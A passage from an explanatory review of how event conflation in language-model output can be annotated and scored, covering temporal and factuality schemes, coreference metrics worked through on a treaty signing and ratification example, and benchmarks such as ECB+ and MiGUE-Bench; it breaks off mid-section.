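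One solution is to put events on separate time axes and compare only events on the same axis. The main axis usually holds the main storyline. Intentions and opinions go on axes that branch off it, hypothetical and generic events go on parallel axes, and negated events are not placed on any axis. Annotators don't have to order "restore" and "killed", because "restore" is an intention and "killed" is on the main axis.

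In the shipping sentence, "announced" and "began" belong on the main axis, and "ship" would most naturally count as an intention. But Ning and colleagues also allow future events on the main axis, so a plan that a writer states as a plain prediction could appear there alongside events that have already happened.

Two experts tried the scheme on about 100 events and 400 relations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 on whether an event belonged on the main axis and 0.84 on the order of events, though the second figure covers only events that both experts had placed on the axis. Crowd workers then answered 86% and 88% of test items correctly on the same two steps, which was accurate enough for Ning and colleagues to build MATRES, a dataset of 36 articles, for about $400.

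Part of the improvement came from asking only which event started first. When crowd workers compared the ends of events, the share who passed the qualifying test fell from 50% to 11%, and accuracy on items with known answers fell from 67% to 37%. Ning and colleagues suspect that writers often leave durations vague or assume that readers know them. Because MATRES records only the order in which events started, it cannot be used to test whether a model distinguishes a begun event from a completed one. It also covers only verbs, so it excludes nouns such as "the launch" and "ratification".

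How an event is marked can depend on the scheme. Of 166 verbs from five texts in *Richer Event Description*, the corpus by O'Gorman and colleagues, 25 were labeled Actual there but did not belong on the main axis according to Ning and colleagues, who considered 11 of them intentions. One was "pay" in a report that Libya had agreed to pay compensation to victims' families. If a chatbot turned that into "Libya paid compensation", the time axes would separate the payment from the agreement, but the Actual label would not help detect the error.

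Others have since reused the scheme. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) introduces OmniTemp, a dataset that follows MATRES but covers all pairs of events in a document instead of only those in nearby sentences. For *Chronocept* (2025), Goel, Pandey and colleagues had students sort parts of AI-written texts into the main axis and seven others. The students' labels overlapped by 62% for single sentences and 73% for longer passages, and they had particular trouble telling generic statements from unchanging states. These figures are not comparable with kappa, but they suggest the axes are not obvious.

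Language models have had difficulty with event order. *GDLLM* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT's best score on MATRES without training examples was 52.4%, and reports a higher score for GPT-4o. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, October 2026) set a much harder task. It gave five models, mostly light and cheap versions, 360 narratives and asked for the relation between every pair of events, chosen from the 13 ways two time intervals can be arranged. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had a macro-F1 of 0.27 out of 1 (an average over the 13 relations that weights rare and common ones equally).

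Formatting explains a large part of that low score. The models had to write their answers as a grid, and Sakhawat and colleagues discarded any row with too many or too few symbols. On the remaining cells, DeepSeek was right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "before". But every model almost always missed partial overlap, and they did worst on flashbacks, where the text tells the later event first. Getting the order of two events wrong is a different error from merging them, so neither result measures conflation.

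### Factuality labels

TimeML's links show how a text presents an event, but the reader must often work out whether the event happened. FactBank, which Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky built on TimeBank and published in 2009, labels this directly. Its annotators judge each event from the viewpoint of each source in the text. In "the firm said it had shipped the order", the firm presents the shipping as certain, but the writer does not commit to it. Cases like this are probably one reason about a third of FactBank's labels are "unknown".

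*MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied five labels of this kind to 112,276 events in 4,480 Wikipedia articles. The table gives the number of events with each label and the F1 score of GPT-4, the strongest general-purpose model tested, using step-by-step reasoning.

| Label | According to the text, the event | Events | GPT-4's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT+ | certainly happened | 105,209 | 94.5 |
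| PS+ | possibly happened | 3,874 | 49.8 |
| CT− | certainly did not happen | 2,330 | 42.6 |
| PS− | possibly did not happen | 540 | 21.6 |
| Uu | cannot be classified | 323 | 5.4 |

None of the five labels means "planned", so "would ship in June" would most naturally count as PS+, along with rumours and guesses. The labels also do not distinguish begun from completed events, because the beginning of an event also certainly happened.

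Nearly 94% of the events are CT+, which inflates some of the figures. Two groups of annotators gave the same label 96.1% of the time, but they would have agreed about 88% of the time if they had assigned labels at random in these proportions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reused 71,274 of the labels that express certainty and found that only 2.1% marked an event as not having occurred.

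DMBERT, the best fine-tuned model, had a macro-F1 of 47.6 out of 100, compared with 42.8 for GPT-4. GPT-4 recognised 59% of the PS+ events in a sample of 2,000 events, while DMBERT recognised 38% of those in the full test set. Models also had trouble identifying the words that justify a label, such as "may", and GPT-4 scored only 19.5 on this. These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, so they are only a historical baseline.

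Li and colleagues also tested whether factuality labels reduce hallucinations about events. They picked events that were not certain to have happened and had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions about them. Three experts corrected the questions and cut them to 450. One document described the bombing of a bus in the Philippines and mentioned claims that the bus company had received threats for refusing to pay protection money. The question was whether the bombing occurred because the company had refused to pay, and the correct answer was "no".

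Without labels, GPT-4 answered 83.3% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when the prompt included labels predicted by another model and to 97.8% with the human labels. The small Llama 3 model improved from 77.6% to 86.2% with predicted labels and 88.9% with human labels.

The gains are large, but the test may exaggerate them. Every question was about an event that was not certain to have happened, so labelling it as uncertain may have given the answer away. There were no questions about real events to show whether the labels made models too sceptical. The answer about the bombing is also debatable, since the document left the motive open. The result supports the idea that marking plans and rumours helps models, but it does not show that marking prevents conflation, because no question was designed to have a counterpart event as the wrong answer.

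### Begun or completed

*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this distinction. "The boy was running in the park" implies that the boy ran, but "The carpenter was building a gazebo" does not imply that he built one, because building has an end he may not have reached. Ma and Miyao wrote 400 items around 100 verbs of each kind and told seven small open-weight models to act as strict logicians and answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

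Six of the seven models inferred completion for 94–100% of verbs like "build", and the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, did so for 53%. Even when the text ruled completion out, for example by saying that a storm had destroyed the gazebo's frame before the roof was on, the models still answered in 46–75% of cases that the work was completed.

Larger models did better in Qwen2.5, the one family that Ma and Miyao tested at several sizes. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, always inferred that the task was completed, while the one with 32 billion correctly withheld judgement on 91% of the unfinished tasks. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may well do better. Ma and Miyao took the correct answers from linguistic theory without asking people, some of whom would probably assume that the gazebo got built.

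One of their attempted remedies was to have the models first imagine three ways the action might have been interrupted. Llama 3.1 then no longer inferred that the carpenter had finished, but it also no longer inferred that the running boy had run, and its accuracy on that kind of item fell from 98% to zero. The model would have scored nearly full marks on a test made up only of unfinished actions.

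Models may also tend to write about future events in the past tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested four models on 29 openings, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", and examined the tense of the next verb. The past tense dominated even for events that were still to come. This is weak evidence of stage confusion, because such an opening makes a past-tense verb likely whatever the date, and the models were not asked whether the event had happened.

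### Annotating a false sentence

An annotator can apply every one of these schemes correctly to a false sentence, such as "The United States ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 1998". The annotator would mark "ratified" as an occurrence on the main axis, use a TLINK to place it within 1998, and label its factuality CT+. Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge from the text alone, and the other schemes also record what a writer presents as true.

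To find the error, an evaluator has to annotate a reliable source in the same way and compare the two. Here, a comparison with the United Nations' treaty record would show that the answer uses the date of the signing for a ratification that never happened. The comparison would not show that ratification is a later stage of the same process, because none of the schemes contains that rule. Annotators can record the order of signing and ratification where an article makes it clear, but only for that article.

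Ning and colleagues deliberately leave out this kind of background knowledge. In one of their examples, someone works hard to submit a paper and later attends a conference. Readers assume the submission came first because they know how conferences work, but the text doesn't even establish that the person submitted the paper. A conflation test needs a separate list of the stages in each process and their order.

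An answer can misstate its source and still be true. Suppose a firm announces in March that it will ship a product in June, and a chatbot that has read only the announcement writes "The firm shipped in June". Comparing the labels on the two statements would show that the chatbot reported a plan as a fact. Its sentence would still be true if the firm shipped on schedule. If shipping did not begin until August, the sentence would be false, but checking it would require a source later than the March announcement.

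## Scoring how a system groups event mentions

Coreference software reads a set of texts and sorts the event mentions into groups, one for each event. A test compares these groups with the ones annotators made. If the software puts a mention of a treaty's signing into the same group as a mention of its ratification, it has made a false merge. If it divides the mentions of the signing between two groups, it has made a false split.

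Only false merges correspond to conflation. A false split may make a program count one signing as two, but the program has not confused that signing with another event. The standard scores combine both errors in one number and differ a lot in how much they deduct for a false merge. They also measure only how a program groups phrases in texts it is given. A chatbot answering from memory produces no groups, so any conclusion drawn from these scores about its truthfulness is an inference.

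### Two systems and eight mentions

Suppose some articles contain five mentions of a treaty's signing and three of its ratification. System A puts all eight in one group. System B puts only one ratification mention in the signing group, so it has a group of six and a group of two. B is better at telling the two events apart.

Each score has a recall, which is the share of the correct grouping that the system reproduced, and a precision, which is the share of the system's grouping that is correct. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the formulas below, K is a correct group, R is one of the system's groups, |K| is the number of mentions in K, and |K ∩ R| is the number in both K and R.

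**MUC.** Marc Vilain and colleagues introduced this score in 1995 for the Message Understanding Conference, which gave it its name. It counts the links needed to hold a group together, which is one fewer than the number of mentions. If the system's groups cut K into p(K) pieces, then:

recall = Σ(|K| − p(K)) / Σ(|K| − 1)

Precision uses the same formula with the correct groups and the system's groups swapped. System A splits none of the correct groups, so its recall is 6/6. Its one group needs seven links, one of them wrong, so its precision is 6/7 and its F1 is 0.92. System B's misplaced mention loses it one link in recall and one in precision, so both are 5/6 and its F1 is 0.83. System A therefore gets the higher MUC score, even though it erased the distinction between the events.

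This happens because merging two complete groups counts as only one wrong link, however large the groups are. Baldwin, Morton and colleagues illustrated the problem in *Description of the UPenn CAMP System as Used for Coreference* with twelve mentions in groups of five, two and five. Merging the group of two with a group of five gives a MUC precision of 90%, and so does merging the two groups of five. They considered the second error more damaging because it links more mentions that do not belong together.

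**B-cubed.** Amit Bagga and Breck Baldwin published this alternative in 1998. It scores every mention separately and then takes the average. For a mention in correct group K and system group R:

precision = |K ∩ R| / |R|, and recall = |K ∩ R| / |K|

System A's group has eight mentions, five about the signing and three about the ratification, so each signing mention has a precision of 5/8 and each ratification mention has a precision of 3/8. The average precision is 0.53 and recall is perfect, so F1 is 0.69. System B has a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.81. In the twelve-mention example, B-cubed precision is 76% for the smaller merge and 58% for the larger one.

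B-cubed still depends on how often the texts mention each event. If a system puts nine mentions of a signing and one mention of the ratification in a single group, its B-cubed F1 is 0.90, although it has conflated the two events as completely as System A did.

**Entity-based CEAF.** Luo (2005), in *On Coreference Resolution Performance Metrics*, objected that B-cubed gives perfect recall to a system that puts everything in one group, even though none of the correct groups appears in its output. CEAF allows each system group to match at most one correct group. The similarity of two groups is:

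φ(K, R) = 2|K ∩ R| / (|K| + |R|)

An algorithm finds the matching with the highest total similarity. Recall is that total divided by the number of correct groups, and precision is the total divided by the number of system groups. System A's only group matches the signing group, with a similarity of 10/13, leaving the ratification group unmatched. Its recall is 0.38, its precision 0.77 and its F1 0.51. System B's groups have similarities of 10/11 and 4/5, so its F1 is 0.85.

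Of these three scores, CEAF penalizes merging whole groups the most. When Luo put the twelve mentions from the earlier example into a single group, the result scored 0.90 on MUC, 0.55 on B-cubed and 0.29 on CEAF. But CEAF can also penalize false splits heavily. In *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, Moosavi and Strube (2016) compared two outputs for a group of eight mentions. One divided all eight into two groups of four and scored 0.44. The other contained only four of the mentions but scored 0.67, because CEAF ignored the correct links in the first output's unmatched group.

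**CoNLL F1** is the arithmetic mean of the three F1 scores. The organisers of the 2011 and 2012 CoNLL coreference competitions used it to rank systems. Researchers had been applying B-cubed and CEAF in several incompatible versions, so Pradhan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions*, released a standard program to compute both measures. CoNLL F1 is still used. For example, Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026) compared twelve collections of texts with it in *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets*.

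### LEA, BLANC and pairwise precision

Two newer scores use every pair of mentions. The eight mentions form 28 pairs, of which 10 are within the signing group, 3 are within the ratification group and 15 combine one mention from each group.

Moosavi and Strube proposed LEA, which finds the share of each group's pairs that the system linked correctly and gives larger groups more weight:

recall = Σ(|K| × correctly linked pairs in K / all pairs in K) / Σ|K|

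Precision is again computed by swapping the two sets of groups. System A linked all 28 pairs, and 13 of those links are correct, so its precision is 0.46 and its F1 is 0.63. When a system produces only one group, LEA precision equals pairwise precision, the share of the system's links that are correct.

BLANC, which Marta Recasens and Eduard Hovy published in 2011, also gives credit for keeping mentions apart. It computes one F1 for the pairs that belong together and another for the pairs that do not, and averages the two. Luo, Pradhan and colleagues (2014), in *An Extension of BLANC to System Mentions*, adapted it for software that has to find the mentions itself. For either kind of pair:

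F1 = 2 × pairs in both groupings / (pairs in the correct grouping + pairs in the system's grouping)

System A scores 0.63 on the pairs of mentions that belong together and zero on the pairs that don't, because it kept no mentions apart. Its BLANC, the average of the two scores, is 0.32.

| Score | System A (merges everything) | System B (misplaces one mention) |
|---|---|---|
| MUC F1 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
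| B-cubed F1 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Entity-based CEAF F1 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| CoNLL F1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| LEA F1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| BLANC | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise precision | 13 of 28 links (46%) | 11 of 16 links (69%) |

The CoNLL average puts the systems in the right order, but few people would guess from a score of 0.71 that System A did not distinguish the events at all. BLANC makes this failure much more obvious here, but the effect would be weaker in a large collection, where most pairs that should stay apart are easy to separate, such as a treaty signing and an earthquake.

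None of the F1 scores shows which kind of mistake a system made. Suppose all eight mentions had referred to the signing and a system had divided them into groups of five and three. It would have made only false splits, but it would get the same score as System A in each of the first six rows. Swapping the correct groups with the system's groups swaps recall and precision, which leaves F1 unchanged.

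With MUC and B-cubed, false merges lower precision and false splits lower recall, at least when the test supplies the mentions, so it helps to look at the two scores separately. CEAF doesn't separate the errors this way. System A made no false splits, but its CEAF recall is half its precision because the ratification group went unmatched.

### How the setup changes the score

Many tests of event coreference give the software the annotators' mentions, so it only has to group them. In ordinary use it would have to find the mentions first. Cattan, Eirew and colleagues (2021), in *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution*, measured the difference on ECB+, the collection of news articles that Vossen and Cybulska also used. Their model's CoNLL F1 fell from 71.1 to 54.4 (out of 100) when it had to find the mentions itself. The lower score also reflects missed mentions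 and phrases the model wrongly took for events, so it doesn't show that the model made more false merges.

Supplying the correct mentions makes MUC's weakness worse. Moosavi and Strube calculated that putting all the correct mentions in the CoNLL 2012 test set into one group would give a MUC F1 of 87.9, compared with 72.6 for the best system of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since that system had to find its own mentions. When they put automatically found mentions into one group, MUC was only 44.3.

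Their results also show that a system can add many false merges and barely lower its average score. They took the best system's output and added 1,350 false merges, each a group of two mentions that the system had missed and that refer to different things. MUC fell from 72.6 to 69.4, but B-cubed rose from 60.5 to 62.2 and CEAF from 57.1 to 58.4, because both give credit for including a real mention even in the wrong group. The average of the three fell only from 63.4 to 63.3. The test covers people and things as well as events, but the formulas are the same.

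An event mentioned only once forms its own group, and counting such groups can reverse the ranking of two systems. Cattan and colleagues built an example from reports about Sanjay Gupta and Regina Benjamin, two people Barack Obama considered for surgeon general. One hypothetical system merges the two nominations. The other keeps them apart but gets the boundaries of two unrelated phrases wrong and misses two other single mentions. The system that merges the nominations wins by 76.8 to 59.2 when single-mention groups are counted, but loses by 57.5 to 86.5 when they are excluded.

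Cattan and colleagues therefore recommend leaving single-mention groups out of the coreference score and reporting separately how well a system finds mentions. On ECB+, a program that never links anything scores 38.8 if these groups count and zero if they don't. Leaving them out has a drawback for a conflation test. If the articles mention a ratification only once, a system still loses points for wrongly adding it to the signing group but gets no credit for correctly keeping it separate.

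Each topic in ECB+ combines articles about two similar events, such as the two nominations, so that software has to tell them apart. Several research teams had their programs first sort the articles into one group per event, then look for coreference only within each group. The sorting was nearly perfect because of the collection's artificial structure. A system that never compares the two nominations cannot merge them, so its score is almost no evidence of whether it would confuse them.

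When Cattan and colleagues kept the similar events together, their model's CoNLL F1 fell from 71.1 to 62.0, with mentions supplied and single-mention groups left out. B-cubed precision fell from 70.2 to 54.1, while MUC precision fell only from 81.9 to 76.3. False merges between similar events probably explain much of the fall in precision. However, B-cubed recall also fell by seven points, so the drop in F1 doesn't measure false merges alone.

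*Streamlining Cross-Document Coreference Resolution* (Cattan, Eirew and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives a real example of such a merge. The model linked "Maurice Cheeks was fired" to "the Sixers fired Jim O'Brien", although these are firings of two different basketball coaches. Sorting the articles by coach beforehand would have prevented this mistake. It is an instance confusion, as are most of the errors that ECB+ was designed to provoke, because its paired events are of the same type. A good score on ECB+ would therefore be weaker evidence that a system can distinguish events of different types, such as a nomination and a confirmation.

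The choice of score can even determine whether a harder setup appears harder. Zhukova and colleagues tested a simple program that groups mentions whose main words have the same dictionary form. They ran it on a collection of football reports, first separately on each set of related articles and then on all the articles together, where it could also merge events from different sets. B-cubed fell from 73.9 to 39.7 and CEAF from 62.6 to 19.6, but MUC rose from 57.6 to 63.6. Part of that rise may reflect real improvement, since pooling the articles also let the program find correct links between sets. Still, someone who looked only at MUC would conclude that the program had become better at telling the events apart.

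The reference groupings used for scoring can also be wrong. In *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025) note that their Korean dataset seems to merge distinct entities by mistake, and that the Hindi one often groups parts with their wholes. A system that correctly separates such entities loses points because the separation is scored as an error.

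### Reporting false merges separately

An evaluator who wants to measure conflation can count the two kinds of mistake directly. In the treaty example, 15 pairs of mentions should be apart and 13 should be together:

| Mistake | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False merges | 15 of 15 pairs (100%) | 5 of 15 pairs (33%) |
| False splits | 0 of 13 pairs (0%) | 2 of 13 pairs (15%) |

Both rates are necessary, because a program that puts every mention in its own group makes no false merges but is useless.

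The false merge rate is informative only if the pairs are hard to tell apart. For example, a collection might have 20 events with five mentions each, and only two of the events, a signing and a ratification, might be easily confused. A system that merges those two and groups everything else perfectly has failed on the only pair of events that tests for conflation. It still scores 0.99 on MUC, 0.97 on B-cubed and 0.96 on CEAF, for an average of 0.98, and 0.97 on BLANC. Its false merge rate over all pairs of mentions is only 0.5%, because 4,725 of the 4,750 pairs that should be separate are easy to tell apart.

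The evaluator should therefore choose the counterpart events in advance and report how often the system merges mentions of one with mentions of the other. Averaging over pairs of events, instead of pairs of mentions, would prevent a heavily reported event from dominating the result. Pairs that are only partly identical, such as a bombing and its explosion, would need separate treatment.

A low false merge rate on well-chosen pairs would show only that a system can separate the events while reading about them. A chatbot could sort "signed" and "ratified" into different groups and still give the signing date when asked for a treaty's ratification date. An evaluator has to check the chatbot's answers to find that error.

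## How well models tell related events apart

The EventCorefBank (ECB), an early collection of news articles with coreference labels, had few events that are easy to confuse. Cybulska and Vossen (2014) pointed out in *Using a sledgehammer to crack a nut?* that it usually covered only one main event of each kind. A program could therefore link every mention of someone entering rehab without checking who it was or when. Cybulska and Vossen added 502 articles about different events of the same kinds to create ECB+, which is still the standard test of event coreference across articles.

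One topic in ECB+ combines reports of the actress Tara Reid entering rehab in 2008 with reports of Lindsay Lohan entering rehab in 2013. Another combines two magnitude 6.1 earthquakes in Indonesia, in 2009 and 2013, and a third covers Apple's announcements of new MacBook Pros in 2009 and 2012. These pairs vary in difficulty. The names alone distinguish Reid from Lohan, while the two Apple announcements share a company, a product line and a verb.

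ECB+ is less useful for studying stage confusion, partly because its annotators labeled only some sentences in each article, typically the first ones. News reports often put background and earlier steps further down, so the annotators probably left much of the text that could cause stage confusion unlabeled.

### Other collections of confusable events

Zhukova and colleagues measured how often the same word refers to different things in each of their twelve collections. They counted the groups of mentions that share a main word and ran the simple program that links mentions with the same main word. The table gives the program's CoNLL F1 on six of the collections, for each set of related articles alone and for all the sets in a topic together.

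| Collection | Texts | Groups per main word | F1, each set alone | F1, sets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB+ | News | 2.2 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| ECB+METAm | ECB+ articles with metaphors for the events | 1.9 | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| FCC-T | Football reports | 4.3 | 64.7 | 41.0 |
| HyperCoref (subset) | News articles connected by hyperlinks | 5.8 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| WEC-Eng | Wikipedia | 6.1 | 83.0 | 58.5 |
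| Gun Violence Corpus | News about shootings | 16.5 | 52.6 | not applicable |

By this measure, ECB+ is one of the less confusing collections. A main word there belongs to 2.2 groups on average, compared with 16.5 in the Gun Violence Corpus, where many articles report that somebody "shot" or "killed" somebody. Combining the paired events in ECB+ lowered the program's score by only 1.3 points, partly because these scores also cover people, places and dates, which make up two thirds of the labeled phrases.

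The program's score of 83.0 on WEC-Eng is little evidence that it can tell related events apart, because each set of mentions there centres on the Wikipedia page of a single event. Its score fell by almost 25 points when it processed several events together.

Some newer annotation instead puts more mentions into one group. *Diverse Word Choices, Same Reference* (Zhukova, Hamborg and colleagues, 2026) relabeled 25 ECB+ articles under looser rules. For one of the Indonesian earthquakes, ECB+ has separate groups for the injured, the missing and a child who died, while the new version puts them all into one group of people who suffered. The rules also treat "met with Donald Trump" and "the planned meeting with Donald" as identical. This suits the paper's aim of studying how newspapers use different words for the same subject. In a conflation test, though, these labels would reward a model for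 confusing a planned event with an event that happened.

### Scores on event coreference

*Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama model could tell if two sentences, each with one marked event, referred to the same event. GPT-3.5 scored a CoNLL F1 of 79.2 on ECB+ but 55.8 on the Gun Violence Corpus, and Llama scored 76.6 and 60.0.

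False merges explain most of that fall. On the Gun Violence Corpus, GPT-3.5 had a B-cubed recall of 83% and a precision of 35%, and Llama had 90% and 38%. So for an average mention, roughly two thirds of the mentions in its group referred to other events. MUC scores, which such merges lower only slightly, were still 85 for GPT-3.5 and 89 for Llama. Grouping may have made the problem worse, since one wrong "yes" can join two large groups. These models are also several generations old.

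ACCI, the specialised method that Yao and colleagues propose, scored 88.4 on ECB+, the highest CoNLL F1 in their comparison with earlier systems. A 2024 system by Nath and colleagues came second with 86.4, but its B-cubed precision was 91.7%, compared with 79.6% for ACCI. ACCI scored higher overall because it missed fewer links, but the 2024 system's higher precision would make it the better one on a test for conflation.

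The 88.4 also comes from a setup with an "oracle" filter, which normally means a filter with access to the correct answers. ACCI scored 82.7 with the ordinary version of that filter and 86.2 when Yao and colleagues built it on a different system.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the complications of grouping. *EventRelBench* (Gong, Zheng and Hu, 2025) contains about 35,000 questions on four relations between events, including 8,617 on coreference drawn from ECB+ and a related collection. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3 Haiku answered 70% of the coreference questions correctly, DeepSeek-V3 69% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 55%. Two groups of annotators agreed on only 83% of a sample covering all four relations, so some of the answers counted as errors may be due to disputable labels.

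### MiGUE-Bench

The most informative recent results come from MiGUE-Bench, a set of 3,290 questions based on Chinese news. Wen, Han and colleagues published it in *From Single- to Cross-Document* in July 2026. For coreference, a model gets two events and their source articles, and chooses between two options. Both events are in the same article in 300 questions, and in different articles in another 300. Questions on subevents have three options.

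Another task tests whether a model can put events in order. Wen and colleagues remove the dates from several articles. The model reads the articles and orders at least three events twice, first by when they started and then by when they ended.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Coreference, one article | Coreference, two articles | Subevents, two articles | Order of starts | Order of ends |
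|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 97 | 96 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 93 | 84 | 87 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95 | 91 | 80 | 66 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 86 | 85 | 82 | 63 |
| Qwen3-Max | 91 | 77 | 81 | 44 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93 | 74 | 72 | 44 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 73 | 62 | 14 | 8 |

All seven models did well when the events were in the same article, and the large differences appeared when the events were in different articles. Qwen3-Max fell from 91% to 77%, while GPT-5.2-Pro fell by only about a point. The three-point gap between GPT-5.2-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 is only about nine questions, so it could be due to chance.

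Some of the tested models also helped write the answer key. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max each labeled the relation between two events, and if they disagreed, a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.5 decided. In a check of 100 labels, 82% were correct. People then reviewed every question in the final benchmark, but any mistakes they missed would favour the models that made them. Claude Opus 4.5 may have settled many of the hardest cases. Qwen3-Max scored 77%, so its advantage cannot have been very large.

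Wen and colleagues also made the test harder than ordinary news reading by favouring pairs that models such as GPT-4o had initially got wrong and leaving out pairs that the text connects with an obvious word such as "afterward" or "because". So 77% is not an estimate of how often Qwen3-Max would be right about two events from a random pair of articles.

Wen and colleagues looked for event pairs across articles by comparing only articles that were published within a month of each other and mention similar events with common participants. This should produce many pairs that are easy to confuse, such as two rounds of the same talks. But it would rarely match a report of one year's summit with a report of the next year's, or coverage of the Vision Pro's announcement with coverage of its first sales eight months later.

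Accuracy's biggest limitation as a measure of conflation is that it combines false merges with false splits. Qwen3-Max got 69 of the 300 cross-article coreference questions wrong. If half of the 300 pairs were different events, the model could have wrongly merged anywhere from none of those pairs, if all 69 errors were false splits, to 46% of them, if all were false merges. Wen and colleagues do not report the types of error or how many pairs were different events.

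The models in the table date from 2025. Later models probably do better, but there seem to be no published scores for them on this benchmark.

### Shared words

A program that compares events can make mistakes by relying on the words used to describe them. Yao and colleagues give an example from ECB+ in which two sentences from different articles both contain "announced" and concern acquisitions by Hewlett-Packard. The ECB+ labels treat these as different events, but the system Yao and colleagues were trying to improve merged them. They explain that one sentence is about the terms of a deal and the other about its strategic purpose. The example is less clear than they suggest, because a difference in emphasis would not by itself make two events. ECB+ does include two Hewlett-Packard acquisitions, of EYP in 2007 and EDS in 2008, which are easy to confuse in this way.

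Yao and colleagues also tested the influence of wording directly. Two sentences reported that the chipmaker AMD had bought the server company SeaMicro, one with "acquire" and the other with "buys". The older system scored the pair at 0.46, just below the 0.5 needed to treat them as one event. When they changed "buys" to "acquire", the score rose to 0.77, although the meaning was the same.

ACCI reduces this effect by combining three scores for each pair:

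final score = score for the full sentences + α × score for the arguments alone − β × score for the event words alone

The last term estimates how similar the two events would look from the words "acquire" and "buys" alone, and subtracts part of that similarity. In another test, Yao and colleagues replaced AMD with Intel in one of the sentences, so the sentences no longer described the same purchase. ACCI's score fell from 0.65 to −0.21.

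Yao and colleagues chose their case studies because the older system failed on them and ACCI did not, so the cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. On the whole of ECB+, the two corrections raised the score modestly, from 87.2 to 88.4. Subtracting nearly all of the word similarity lowered the score to 84.1, because similar wording is also real evidence that two events are the same.

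Zhukova and colleagues' comparison is further evidence that wording matters a lot in ECB+. On events alone, the same-word program scored 61 on the original articles but only 28 on ECB+METAm, in which GPT-4 had replaced the event words with metaphors. The program only matches words, so this result reflects the dataset, not how language models read it.

If a chatbot had the same weakness, it would be more likely to confuse two elections with each other than a signing with a ratification, because "signed" and "ratified" are different words. It would be most likely to confuse stages of an event when people use one word for several of them, such as "launch".

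### Missing details

Two sentences can also seem to describe the same event because the details that distinguish them are elsewhere in the article. Li, Han and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Event Extraction in Large Language Model*, that an event's participants often appear far from the word for the event, or only as a pronoun. The system then has to work out from the rest of the article who "he" or "the company" is. Mentions may also share some details, such as the participants, but differ in others, such as the time.

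In Yao and colleagues' test, the prompt gave GPT-3.5 and Llama only the two sentences, without the rest of the article. A sentence such as "Police said he shot two people" could fit dozens of reports in the Gun Violence Corpus. The missing context may be one reason for the many false merges on that corpus, though nobody seems to have rerun the test with full articles. In such cases, the sensible answer may be that the sentences do not contain enough information to decide, but the prompt required a choice between "same" and "different".

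### Plans recorded as events

Before building MiGUE-Bench, Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the events in some articles and checked its mistakes by hand. They found six common types. Three of them involve treating something as an event although the text does not say it happened:

- No-Occurrence: the model marks a plan, an intention or a prediction.
- Negated-Claim: it marks something that the text says did not happen.
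- Assumption: it marks something that appears only as a condition, a hypothesis or advice.

The other types are metaphors, nouns for the participants or results of an event, and words that only comment on an event.

Wen and colleagues then used these mistakes as wrong options in 330 questions, in which a model had to choose all the words in a sentence that refer to real events. Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 of 86 out of 100, GPT-5.2-Pro 84, Gemini 3 Pro 72 and Qwen3-Max 65. The scores cover all six types, so they do not show how often a model chose a plan.

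Marking "ship" as an event in "the firm will ship in June" is also a milder error than writing that the firm shipped. Under TimeML's rules it would not be an error, because annotators mark planned events too and record separately that they are plans. The mistake becomes a stage confusion if software copies the marked events into a timeline of things that happened.

Phrases that contain one event inside another carry a similar risk. Li, Han and colleagues give the example "the announcement of a merger", where the announcement has happened but the merger may not have. They note that methods that assign one label to each stretch of text have difficulty with such phrases.

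### Parts, wholes and endings

Even the best models in MiGUE-Bench often misjudged whether one event was part of another. GPT-5.2-Pro answered 82% of the cross-article subevent questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 84%, well below their scores on coreference. In EventRelBench, ERNIE 3.5 got only 20% right on this relation and DeepSeek-V3 39%. If these questions had two options, as the matching training questions did, both scores were below the 50% expected from guessing. Their answers may reflect a different definition of the relation from the annotators'.

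These scores are only indirect evidence that models confuse an event with one of its parts. MiGUE-Bench has separate questions for coreference and subevents, so a wrong answer on a subevent question means that the model was wrong about which event contains the other, or about whether either does. A model could make that mistake and still distinguish a tournament from its final.

The ordering task is closer to a practical error, confusing an event that has begun with one that is complete. Gemini 3 Pro correctly ordered events by when they started in 66% of cases and by when they ended in 38%. Most models showed a similar drop, though GPT-5.2-Pro's score fell by only one percentage point. Wen and colleagues conclude that models have a limited understanding of how long events last.

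Part of the drop may come from the articles, because news reports often leave out when something finished. The crowd workers in Ning and colleagues' study of event order also did much worse at ordering the ends of events than their starts. Putting two ends in the wrong order is a different error from claiming that an unfinished project is complete.

### More documents

An obvious remedy for missing details is to give the model more articles, but these may describe yet more events that look alike. Wen and colleagues tested two systems that retrieve additional documents. The results on cross-article coreference were mixed:

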